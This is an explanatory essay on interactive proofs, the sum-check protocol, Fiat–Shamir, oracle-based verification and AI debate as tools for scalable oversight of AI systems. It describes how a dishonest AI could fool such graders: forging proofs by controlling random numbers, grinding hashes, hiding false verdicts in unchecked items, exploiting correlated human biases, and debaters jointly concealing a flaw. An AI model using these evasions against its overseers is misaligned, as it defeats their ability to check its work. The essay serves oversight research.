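The honest prover usually has to do far more work than is needed to find the answer. For a formula with 100 variables, the prover computes its first message in the sum-check protocol by adding up 2⁹⁹ terms for each value of T it evaluates. Some hard work is unavoidable, because if a polynomial-time prover could handle every unsatisfiable formula, the verifier could run that prover itself, giving a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. But the standard prover goes through all the assignments even when a SAT solver could settle the formula quickly.

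A strong game player has the same difficulty, because being able to win is not enough to answer the verifier's questions. The player may know a winning strategy after examining only a small part of the tree, but the prover's messages depend on the whole tree, including replies to bad moves. They also concern points such as x₁ = 5, which don't correspond to any position in the game.

Faster counting algorithms can reduce the prover's work. Goenka and Jhanwar adapted the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, because those algorithms count solutions and the prover needs sums in which each assignment has a different weight. For formulas whose number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables n, the prover's time falls from about 2ⁿ to 2^(cn/√(log n)), where c is a constant. The verifier's part stays the same. They note that neither of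 the underlying algorithms offers a proven practical gain at realistic sizes.

Another drawback is that the verifier learns that the claim is true but not why. In the game above, the first message shows that setting x₁ to true wins and setting it to false loses. But the later messages concern x₁ = 5, so they don't tell the verifier how to choose x₃ once the second player has set x₂. Cryptographers often want the verifier to learn as little as possible. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) notes that an interactive proof may reveal the witness, and zero-knowledge proofs are designed to prevent this. But someone who wants to learn from an AI's reasoning, or to find out whether it used an acceptable method, needs the explanation. Bouton's rule for Nim, by contrast, lets a person check a winning move and also choose the next one.

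The verifier's questions must also be unpredictable. Suppose the prover who claims five solutions knows in advance that the first random number will be 2. It can send 2 + 3T − 2T², which equals 0 at T = 2, as the true polynomial does. The remaining claim is then true, so the prover can answer honestly and pass every later check. The verifier can therefore reveal each random number only after it has received the polynomial for that round. A record of the conversation doesn't convince anyone else, since the two parties could have agreed on the numbers beforehand.

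Finally, someone has to write the claim out in full as a formula, because the verifier needs the text in the last step, when it computes g at a point like (5, 7, 3). Knowing which assignments satisfy the formula is not enough. Goenka and Jhanwar point out that writing every clause twice squares the polynomial but leaves the solutions the same. In the counting example, the value at (5, 7, 3) would change from 50 to 50², or 76.

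Unlike the rules of chess, many questions about an AI's work can't be written as a formula. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) discuss an AI that drafts a legal contract, where human judgement decides whether each passage is correct. A person can answer "yes" or "no" about a passage, but this gives the verifier no formula to evaluate at other values, such as 5. The proof of IP = PSPACE therefore doesn't work when the claim depends on human judgement as an oracle.

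### Provers whose work stays close to the computation

An AI that has just run a long computation may have time for a proof that takes ten times as long, but not one that takes exponentially longer. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced doubly efficient interactive proofs for such cases. If the computation takes T steps, the honest prover's time must be polynomial in T, and the verifier must need much less time than T, since otherwise it could repeat the computation itself.

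Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit with layers of additions and multiplications, from the input at the bottom to the output at the top. A polynomial encodes the values in each layer, and each value is a sum over values in the layer below. The sum-check protocol reduces the claim about the output to a claim about the value of the next layer's polynomial at a random point. Repeating this for each layer leads to a claim about the input, which the verifier already has.

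The verifier does a little work for each layer, so the method suits computations with many operations but few layers, which many processors could share. According to *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026), the method covers every computation that uses only logarithmic memory, which is enough to store a fixed number of positions in the input.

The method also works for a game tree, but the prover has to evaluate the whole tree. In the earlier example with ten half-moves, that means 5.9 × 10¹⁴ lines, while a good search might find the win after looking at tens of millions of positions. The proof could then take the prover more than a million times as much computation as finding the move. The verifier's work stays small because the circuit needs only a few layers per half-move, plus those for the rules.

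In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum extended doubly efficient proofs to computations that have to run one step after another, as long as they don't use too much memory. The prover divides the run into blocks and sends the state of the memory at the end of each. With a single prover, there is no opponent to point out a false block, and a verifier who checked a few blocks at random would probably miss it. The three found a way to check all the blocks together with much less work than checking them separately, and they applied it repeatedly to build proofs for longer and longer runs.

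Their result covers polynomial-memory computations that take polynomial time, and some that take slightly longer. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) raises the limit on running time to n to the power of roughly √(log n / log log n), for inputs of length n. If the computation takes T steps, the honest prover takes T times a polynomial in n. The verifier's time grows with the square of the memory, so the saving is greatest for long computations that use little memory. Neither result covers exponentially long searches in general, even those that use only polynomial memory.

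### Working programs for formulas and games

For three decades after Shamir's theorem, nobody used these protocols to check the output of SAT solvers or similar programs. The main obstacle was the honest prover, which had to go through every assignment. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues estimate that at ten million assignments per second, such a prover could handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes. Since 2023, a group based mainly at the Technical University of Munich has built three programs whose provers use better algorithms.

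*Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) uses binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that branch on one variable at a time, in a fixed order, with identical parts merged. The researchers noticed that each diagram corresponds to exactly one polynomial of the kind left after the reduction step. The polynomials from before the reduction correspond to intermediate stages in the usual method for combining two diagrams. A solver that uses these diagrams therefore produces everything the prover needs as it runs, and only has to evaluate the polynomials at the verifier's random points.

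Couillard and colleagues' program, blic, solves quantified formulas. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, it solved 96 of 172 competition problems, while three established solvers solved 98, 87 and 91. They also tested it on a two-player game in which the players place dominoes in a row. For the largest version, the solver and prover took 25 seconds, and the verifier confirmed the winner in about one second. The messages totalled 132 mebibytes, compared with about 7,465 for the conventional proof from another solver. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a billion.

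The domino result is a working example of a weak verifier confirming a forced win, but the game is easy to solve. Both players have the same moves, so a short calculation using the Sprague–Grundy theorem gives the winner. Part of the speed difference comes from the programming language, since the other solver and its checker are written in Python.

The second program, icdp, proves that formulas are unsatisfiable. Its prover follows the Davis–Putnam procedure, a 1960 method that removes one variable at a time by applying the resolution rule in every possible way. The usual arithmetization doesn't work because it mixes the clauses that contain "x" with those that contain "not x" in the polynomial. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues solve this by writing "not x" as x³. The two groups of clauses then appear in the coefficients of different powers of x, and multiplying these coefficients has the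 same effect as the resolution rule.

*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the newest program, ResCertify, on 2,890 formulas with up to 250 variables. ResCertify works with any resolution proof, so the prover can use the output of a much faster solver.

| Program | Verifier's time | Cost to the prover |
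|---|---|---|
| blic | 1 second for the largest domino game, compared with 86 minutes to check the conventional proof | about 2.8 times the time for computing the diagrams |
| icdp | at most 0.2 milliseconds, compared with up to 347 for a conventional checker | about 100,000 times as slow as a modern solver |
| ResCertify | about 1,000 times as fast as a conventional checker on the larger formulas | about 150 times the solver's running time |

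These verifiers are much faster than conventional checkers, but the formulas are small by the standards of modern solvers. The prover also needs a proof to work from. Every resolution proof of the pigeonhole formulas is very long, so ResCertify's prover has to produce a very long proof even though the verifier doesn't have to read it.

ResCertify also assumes that there are two provers who can't communicate, or one prover who answers certain questions from a fixed table without adapting to earlier questions. The tested version trusts the prover to meet this requirement and checks only whether the proof in the table is correct. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues warn that a verifier can't confirm that two provers are independent, so protocols of this type are unsuitable "when security is needed". These protocols are useful for catching a bug in a solver, but an AI trying to deceive its grader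 could break the assumption on purpose.

### A grader who reads finished text

When a developer uses process supervision, the grader usually scores the reasoning after the AI has written it. By then the AI has committed to every step, but the grader asks no questions, so Shamir's theorem doesn't apply. A polynomial-time grader that makes no random choices can confirm only claims in NP. An AI could include a sum-check conversation in its text and supply the "random" numbers itself, but this would prove nothing, as the forged proof of five solutions shows.

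A finished text can still contain a convincing proof if the AI doesn't control the random numbers. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed computing each one from the preceding messages with a hash function, a public procedure whose output is hard to predict. The grader can repeat the calculation to check that the AI used the right numbers. But a dishonest AI can try different polynomials until the hash function gives a lucky number. With the prime 101 and two lucky numbers, this takes about 50 attempts. With 2⁶¹ − 1, the prime that blic and ResCertify use, it would take about 10¹⁸.

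Soundness then holds only against provers with limited computing power, and it depends on an unproved assumption about the hash function. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that short proofs with this weaker soundness are already widely used in practice. An AI could attach one to the statement "this program, run on this data, outputs 42", and the grader would not need to run the program, though the statement still has to be fully formal.

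Developers could also let the grader ask questions during training. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Amit, Goldwasser and others on "self-proving models", which learn to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier through an interactive proof. That work concerns computations for which such proofs already exist.

Ordinary follow-up questions are much worse at catching errors than the questions in sum-check. In an essay or an ordinary proof, a question about a random step is likely to miss a single error. In sum-check, a false claim forces the prover to send a polynomial that is wrong at almost every point, so one random question is very likely to expose the error.

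## The same method when the checker relies on human judgement

Suppose an AI drafts a contract with 10,000 clauses and claims that the whole contract is sound. A lawyer can tell whether a clause is acceptable by reading it. A program could test the AI's claim by showing the lawyer every clause and combining the 10,000 verdicts according to a fixed rule. The rule is ordinary code, but nobody can write the lawyer's judgement down as a formula.

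Complexity theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. An oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, although a real lawyer may not. A database or the web can also serve as an oracle. The prover and the verifier may both query it. The aim is to save the lawyer's time, so the verifier should need far fewer than 10,000 verdicts.

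### Where sum-check breaks down

Suppose the AI claims that the lawyer would accept 9,700 of the clauses. The verifier can't check this sum with the sum-check protocol, because it would have to ask the lawyer about a clause that does not exist. The protocol gives each clause a 14-digit binary number and counts each verdict as 1 or 0. After 14 rounds, the verifier needs the value for a clause whose digits are random numbers such as 5, 7 and 3, but the real clauses are numbered using only 0s and 1s.

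One can define a value at such a point from the real verdicts, but this doesn't help. Take a contract with only four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, with verdicts v₀, v₁, v₂ and v₃. The simplest polynomial that matches the verdicts has this value at (5, 7):

24v₀ − 28v₁ − 30v₂ + 35v₃

The value is 1 if all four clauses are acceptable and 31 if only the third is bad. Because every verdict affects the value, a random point can expose a single error, but the verifier also needs every verdict to compute the value. The prover could supply the value, but the verifier could not check it.

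A result relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle for which some problems in coNP have no interactive proofs (discussed in Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*, 2026).

To see why this can happen, suppose a contract has 2ⁿ clauses and the claim is that none of them is bad. A program with little memory can query the clauses one after another, so the problem is in PSPACE. A verifier can query only polynomially many, so there is some clause it almost never queries when talking with an honest prover. If that clause were the only bad one, a dishonest prover could send the same messages, and the verifier would almost always accept. Debate between two opposing provers, by contrast, can decide every PSPACE problem with any oracle.

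Two results from 2026 concern BQP, the class of yes-or-no problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Every problem in BQP has an interactive proof when there is no oracle, but in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026), Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle for which some BQP problems have none. Aaronson and colleagues proved that, with any classical oracle, every BQP problem has an interactive proof with several provers who can't communicate with each other. Fortnow reports that together these results give the first oracle for which several provers can prove more than a single prover can, which answers a question from his 1989 thesis.

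### Whether a result must relativize to matter for AI safety

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving and the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a heuristic for judging which results bear on AI safety. Chen and colleagues quote the team as saying that, to be relevant, "an interactive proof result must relativize", because a verifier can consult people only as oracles. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) add in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that nobody knows what future AI systems will be capable of, so a guarantee should not depend on what the parties can consult.

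The team acknowledged that someone might find an application that breaks the heuristic. "Any oracle" includes oracles whose answers follow no pattern, whereas a lawyer who accepts one confidentiality clause will usually accept a similar one. A method that used such regularities could work for people but fail for some oracles. But to prove that it worked, someone would have to state the regularities precisely. The requirement also doesn't apply to the formal parts of a task. A program can check whether every cross-reference in the contract points to an existing clause, and the ordinary protocols can prove that the program ran correctly.

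### Why a fragile conclusion needs nearly every verdict

Suppose the contract is sound only if every clause is acceptable, and the verifier asks the lawyer about 100 of its 10,000 clauses. When an honest prover defends a flawless contract, the average clause comes up 1 per cent of the time, so at least one clause comes up no more often than that. Now suppose this clause is bad. A dishonest prover can run the honest prover's program and pretend that the lawyer accepted the clause. The conversation will be the same as for the flawless contract unless the verifier asks about the bad clause. To catch the lie nine times out of ten, the verifier would need about 9,000 verdicts.

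*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) turns this idea into a general impossibility result. It uses the random oracle model (ROM), in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed. The paper proves that for some computations that make t oracle queries, every verifier must make a number of queries proportional to t, however many messages it exchanges with the prover.

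Assuming that the dishonest prover has limited computing power, as proofs based on hash functions do, doesn't help either. In the contract example, the dishonest prover does the same work as the honest one and changes one answer, so cheating is no harder than proving honestly.

### A conclusion that survives some wrong verdicts

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues showed that one prover can be enough if the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer changes a later question, the oracle's correct answer to the new question does not count as an error.

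Suppose the contract passes if more than 95 per cent of its clauses are acceptable, and the lawyer would accept 9,400 of them. The contract would fail even with 100 wrong verdicts, so the conclusion is robust for ε = 1 per cent. A dishonest prover who claims that the contract passes has to misreport at least 101 verdicts.

In the simplest protocol, the prover publishes a list of all 10,000 verdicts. A computer counts them, and the lawyer then judges 300 clauses chosen at random. The lawyer has a less than 5 per cent chance of missing all 101 false verdicts. Without the list, the lawyer would have to judge about 1,300 random clauses to tell whether 94 or 95 per cent are acceptable with the same risk of error. The number of checks is proportional to 1/ε, so an ε of 1 per cent requires about 100 checks, multiplied by a constant that depends on the confidence required. If every clause had to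 be acceptable, one false verdict would be enough to make the prover's claim wrong, and 300 checks would find it only 3 per cent of the time.

As in sum-check, the prover must commit itself before it learns the verifier's random choices. Here it does so by publishing the list. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves that a deterministic check of a written proof can't work with few queries, even for robust computations. If a grader always checks the same clauses, the AI can put its false verdicts in the others.

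### How to check a list without reading it

In this simple protocol, the verifier's computer reads the whole list and applies the rule to it. Chen and colleagues designed protocols for computations so long that the verifier can't do that. Their protocols use interactive proofs of proximity, which Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson introduced in 2013. The verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. It accepts if the list has a certain property and the prover is honest. It will probably reject if more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change for the list to have the property. It may accept a list that narrowly lacks the property. This is good enough for a robust computation, because if the contract fails, the true list of verdicts is far from every list that would pass.

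The verifier has no reliable copy of the list, so it has to get the entries from the prover. If the questions don't depend on earlier verdicts, the protocol has three steps:

1. The prover and the verifier run the proof of proximity for the claim that the list leads to a pass. This determines which entries the verifier needs, on the order of 100 of them.
2. The prover sends those entries, each a question with its verdict, and the lawyer confirms the verdicts.
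3. The prover uses an ordinary interactive proof to show that the program really would ask these questions. This step needs no human judgement.

If every check succeeds, the entries match the true list, so the guarantee of the proof of proximity applies.

The protocol becomes more complicated when later questions depend on earlier verdicts. Suppose the lawyer first says what type each clause is, and the program then asks a question suited to that type. The third step now depends on the lawyer's judgement too. A second proof of proximity, for the first layer of verdicts, isn't enough, because a single wrong type can change a question. Several slightly false lists of types could each justify different questions, and the prover could choose among them after learning which entries the verifier wants.

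The prover therefore starts by sending checksums, which are numbers calculated from each layer of the list. They are chosen so that no two lists close to the true one have the same checksums. For example, if at most one of four verdicts is false, two checksums are enough: the sum of the verdicts and the sum of the positions of the 1s. For the true verdicts 1, 1, 0, 1, these are 3 and 7. Changing one verdict gives 2 and 6, 2 and 5, 4 and 10, or 2 and 3, so the two numbers identify the list. If up to 100 entries may be false, 200 similar numbers are enough. The verifier then works backwards from the last layer to the first, where the questions depend only on the contract.

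A third protocol uses cryptography. The prover computes a short fingerprint of the whole list with a hash function and sends it to the verifier. It then proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint that leads to a pass. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, or 200 for the contract. If more than 1 per cent of the verdicts are false, the verifier has about a 13 per cent chance of missing them all. Repeating the protocol reduces this chance.

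In the table, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 2^σ for the first two protocols. The numbers for both leave out constant factors, and those for the second also leave out logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Oracle queries by the verifier | For the contract, with ε = 1% | Dishonest prover's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | σ/ε | 100σ | unlimited |
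| Robust, questions in d layers | σd/ε | 100σd | unlimited |
| Robust, with cryptography | 2/ε | 200 | polynomial time |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | not applicable | polynomial time |

The first two protocols save the lawyer more work than they save the verifier's computer. The computer's running time still grows with the product of the circuit's depth and the number of verdicts that can be wrong while the conclusion still holds. The cryptographic version avoids this growth.

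### Oracles that can answer at any point

The last row of the table concerns oracles that are themselves polynomials of low degree and can be queried at points like (5, 7). The conclusion doesn't have to be robust here. The prover commits to one polynomial encoding all the questions and another encoding all the answers, and proves that the program reaches the claimed result with these answers. The verifier then picks a random point, obtains the values of both polynomials there, and queries the oracle once to check that it returns the answer polynomial's value when given the question polynomial's value. If even one answer is false, the committed answers and the oracle's answers are two different polynomials, which agree at only a few points.

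Chen and colleagues note that any database can be converted into an oracle of this kind. Someone then has to supply values at points that don't correspond to any entry, and each of these values depends on the whole database. A trusted database operator could supply them, but a lawyer could not.

### Rewinding the prover

Three months later, Guan and colleagues replaced checksums and cryptography with the ability to reset an AI to a saved state, which isn't possible with ordinary provers. After the AI has worked out the whole list, the verifier saves its state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The AI doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adapt its answers to what was asked before. The verifier again needs on the order of 1/ε verdicts. After reading the program once in advance, its computer needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input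 and output plus 1/ε. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

Guan and colleagues also built a working version, the first for any protocol of this type. They used a program as the oracle instead of a person. The program guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The computation ran it on many random selections of pixels from one image and took a majority vote. For votes of 256 to 67 million queries, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier took an eighth as long as running the vote directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

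Such a majority vote is an easy case. The 76 checks give this much confidence only if changing the result would require changing about 30 per cent of the votes. A random poll of a few hundred votes would settle so clear a majority without any prover. The protocol is more useful when the margin is narrow or when the program does something more complicated than counting the answers.

### Whether human-judged tasks are robust

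Chen and colleagues give two reasons to expect robustness. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few of their answers is "not very meaningful". Designers can also add redundancy by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The first reason fits conclusions that add up many small judgements, such as whether a contract is clearly written. It doesn't fit the equally meaningful conclusion that a contract is unsound, because one clause that gives away the company makes it unsound however good the other 9,999 are. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) distinguishes these cases with a more general measure of fragility, fractional block sensitivity, which is n when all n items must pass and much lower for a majority vote.

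Having several lawyers judge each clause reduces the effect of accidental mistakes on such a conclusion, but it doesn't make a deliberate lie easier to find with spot checks. Suppose three lawyers judge every clause, the majority decides, and every clause must still pass. A dishonest prover now has to misreport two verdicts out of 30,000 instead of one out of 10,000, so the fraction of false verdicts it needs falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 15,000.

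Extra lawyers also help less if they tend to make the same mistakes. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda, describes human biases as "highly correlated across time and across different judges". If all three lawyers misread the same kind of indemnity clause, their majority verdict is wrong. An AI drafting the contract can choose wording that people tend to misjudge. None of these protocols would detect this, because they treat the lawyer's verdict as the truth.

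AISI also expects most practical computations to contain at least one point where a single mistake can ruin the result. For example, the program might first ask which country's law governs the contract and base every later question on the answer, so one wrong verdict would change all the others.

Even a suitable rule can be fragile for a particular contract. Under the 95 per cent rule, two false verdicts are enough to pass a contract with 9,499 acceptable clauses. Chen and colleagues require robustness for every input, which excludes this rule if such a contract is possible. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input at hand, but the verifier can't tell how close a contract is to the threshold without knowing the verdicts.

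The protocols also assume that the honest prover can query the oracle as often as it needs to. If the lawyer had to give the AI all 10,000 verdicts, the method would save the lawyer no work, so in practice the AI would have to predict them. An honest AI that predicted 99 per cent of them correctly would pass all 300 checks only about 5 per cent of the time. A verifier that tolerated some mismatches would need a wider margin or more verdicts.

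One of the open questions Chen and colleagues list is which realistic tasks are robust. Spot checks of the contract can support the claim that fewer than 1 per cent of its clauses are bad, but not the claim that none are.

### Other ways to handle a fragile conclusion

Signatures offer one way to prove that every clause is acceptable. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) have the oracle digitally sign each answer. The prover can then show that it holds 10,000 signed approvals, and the verifier doesn't need to ask the lawyer again. The method works for every computation, robust or not, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The lawyer still has to read every clause once, so the method saves human work only if many parties need to check the same contract or the same clauses appear in other contracts.

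Debate instead uses a second AI to look for the bad clause and point it out to the lawyer. Chen and colleagues object that the two AIs must be equally capable and have proper incentives to argue against each other, and at least one must be truthful. They doubt the last condition most, because it depends on lies being harder to construct than to refute. Guan and colleagues add that supervision matters most when developers don't know whether they can trust any of their models.

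Their own protocols replace these assumptions about the AIs with an assumption about the task. Developers can examine a task's rule before training starts, which is easier than establishing that a model is truthful. But the rule fails that examination when a single clause decides the outcome, even though an honest opponent would need only one verdict from the lawyer to expose the clause. If both AIs overlook the clause or conceal it, the lawyer may never read it.

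## Debate, where two provers argue and the judge checks one point

An opponent who knows which of a contract's 10,000 clauses is bad can point to it, and the lawyer then has to judge only that clause. Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for supervising AI in 2018. Two AI systems, here Alice and Bob, compete to convince a judge:

1. Alice and Bob both see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
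3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner. One side's win is the other's loss.

The judge might follow an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Developers would have a model debate a copy of itself and reward the winning side. After training, users would need only the answer from the second step.

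Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing the advantages of every destination, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered "Hawaii" instead of raising the passport, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

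### Each statement adds a quantifier

Irving and colleagues again replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, to see which questions a debate can settle. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". Each statement adds one "there is" or "for every" to the condition under which Alice can win.

| Statements | Alice can win exactly when | Class | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H accepts the question alone | P | Does a times b equal N? |
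| 1 | there is an x that makes H accept | NP | Can this formula be satisfied? |
| 2 | there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts | Σ₂P | Does a shorter formula do the same job as this one? |
| n, a fixed number | n quantifiers alternate, starting with "there is" | ΣₙP | Can White force mate within a fixed number of moves, on a board of any size? |
| polynomially many | the quantifiers alternate to the end of the debate | PSPACE | Who wins the formula game? |

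In the Σ₂P example, Alice writes a shorter formula, and Bob looks for an assignment on which it gives a different result from the original. The judge only has to evaluate both formulas on that assignment. The holiday question has the same form if the judge can rank any two destinations. Alice has to name the best one, because Bob can beat any other choice by naming a better one.

Debates with a fixed number of statements correspond to the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Most complexity theorists expect each additional statement to let debates decide more problems, but nobody has proved it. If P equalled NP, every level would equal P.

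The mathematics is much older than the proposal to use it for AI. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker credits the result for a fixed number of rounds to Stockmeyer and Wrathall and the result for PSPACE to Chandra and Stockmeyer, both from 1976. Drucker also describes Shamir's interactive proofs as debates in which one of the two players makes only random moves instead of trying to win.

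### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues states that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof uses the formula game, in which two players take turns setting variables:

1. Take any yes-or-no question in PSPACE. A polynomial-time procedure translates it into a formula game that the first player can force a win in exactly when the answer is "yes".
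2. Alice plays first and Bob second. Each statement in the debate is a value for one variable.
3. When every variable has a value, the judge checks the clauses. Alice wins if they all hold, and Bob wins if one fails.
4. If the answer is "yes", Alice has a winning strategy and can win whatever Bob does. If the answer is "no", Bob has one. With optimal play, the winner is therefore the side with the right answer.

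The judge sees only one finished assignment, no matter how many the players could have reached. Unlike sum-check, a debate never needs a value at a point such as x₁ = 5, so the result still holds when the judge consults an oracle.

*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate experiments at OpenAI, explains why this form of debate can't go beyond PSPACE. A program can find the winner by trying every possible debate and backtracking, which takes only about as much memory as one transcript.

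### A false count of primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about the number of primes in a range. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half to dispute. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
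|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 8, 3 from 9 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 12, 2 from 13 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 14, 1 from 15 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, then tests whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. Wherever Alice puts the error, Bob has a false half to choose, because two true counts can't add up to a false total. If Alice had claimed the true total, six, she could have given true counts at every later step, and Bob could not have won.

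Bob has to choose correctly every time. If Bob disputes the range from 1 to 8 in the first round, Alice's count of four for that range is true, so Alice wins with a false total. An opponent who chose halves by tossing a coin would catch this lie with probability 1/16.

For all numbers of up to 300 digits, the debate takes 997 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 10¹⁵⁰ steps. If Bob picked a half at random each round, he would have practically no chance of finding the error, so the debate works only if he can tell which half is false.

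The same halving settles disputes about a long simulation if each step follows from the one before, but it fails if the steps are random. Suppose Alice reports that a fair coin came up heads 100 times in a row. Each toss is plausible, so Bob can't point to a false one, although the whole sequence is almost impossible. One could fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to debate such simulations. They leave finding a natural protocol for random simulations as an open problem.

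### What one finished game shows

Go is the most natural example, because the debate is the game itself. If AlphaZero proposes a move that no human player is strong enough to grade, a second copy can reply, and the two can alternate moves until the game ends. Even a novice can then check that both sides followed the rules and count the score.

The finished game is one line out of an enormous tree, but it settles whether Alice's proposed move wins, provided the loser played perfectly. If Alice beats a perfect Bob, the move wins, because Bob would have found a refutation if there were one. If she plays perfectly after the move and still loses, the move loses. A single game between two perfect players therefore gives the result of the whole tree.

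A novice can't tell from the score whether the loser played perfectly. When players are imperfect, the result is evidence about both the move and the players, and its strength depends on how often they make mistakes.

Suppose the judge initially thinks Alice's move is equally likely to win or lose. If players of this strength win 90 per cent of games from winning positions and 20 per cent from losing ones, a win for Alice raises the probability that her move is a winning one to 82 per cent. If the figures are 60 and 40 per cent, a win raises it only to 60 per cent. More games help if the players' mistakes vary, but two copies of one program may overlook the same reply every time.

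In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes explained the reasoning behind debate using a tree of arguments. One debater has the tree in mind, and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the walk ends at a sound leaf, the judge can be confident in the whole tree. This inference holds only if the second debater would have found a flawed leaf had there been one.

The score also doesn't identify the move that lost the game. Under ideal conditions, debate gives developers a reliable score only for the game as a whole. Irving and colleagues considered a version in which the judge scores each pair of statements separately, and noted that this may be much harder. An amateur who can easily see who won a game of Go often can't tell which moves were mistakes.

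Some games are too long to finish within a debate's move limit. If the limit is 100 moves, Alice can claim that 100 moves are not enough to settle the question and then try to prolong the game past the limit. Bob refutes her claim if he wins within the limit. A debater can therefore admit ignorance, but has to defend the admission against an opponent who may know more.

### One side writes out the work and the other points to an error

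The judge reads every statement in the debates above, but only a few bits in a method called cross-examination. One debater writes out an entire computation, and the other points to a single wrong step.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for circuits of logical gates with two inputs each. Take a circuit that computes "(a and b) or (c and d)", where a, c and d are 1 and b is 0. The first gate gives 0, the second gives 1, and the third combines them into an output of 1. Suppose Alice claims that the output is 0 and writes down 0 for all three gates. Bob points to the second gate. The judge reads Alice's value for it, 0, and its two inputs, c = 1 and d = 1. Alice loses because "1 and 1" gives 1.

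If Alice had written the correct value for the second gate, Bob could have pointed to the third. Every account with a false output has at least one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, because otherwise the output would be correct. If the output really is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has no error to point to.

For a circuit of s gates, with s rounded up to a power of two, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob means, one bit for Alice's value and two for the gate's inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits. In the small example this is five bits, more than the four bits of the input, so the method saves nothing. For 2³⁰ gates, about a billion, the judge reads 33 bits.

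Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the Debate Query Complexity (DQC) of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read, counting bits of both the question and the transcript. They give a second method, in which the debaters walk down the circuit from the output, taking turns to choose an input of the current gate. The judge then reads one bit per layer and one bit of the question. This works well for shallow circuits, but for a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers the judge has to read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

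#### Logarithmic reading for all of PSPACE

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that a problem is in PSPACE/poly exactly when its DQC on questions of n bits is at most a constant times log n. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by also giving the program a text of polynomial length, which must be the same for all questions of a given length.

One direction of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge. Any problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate of polynomial length whose judge can be written as a circuit of polynomial size. After the debate, Alice writes out every step of the judge's calculation, and Bob points to a step he claims is wrong. The real judge checks only the gate for that step. The number of bits this takes is logarithmic in the size of the circuit, and so at most a constant times log n.

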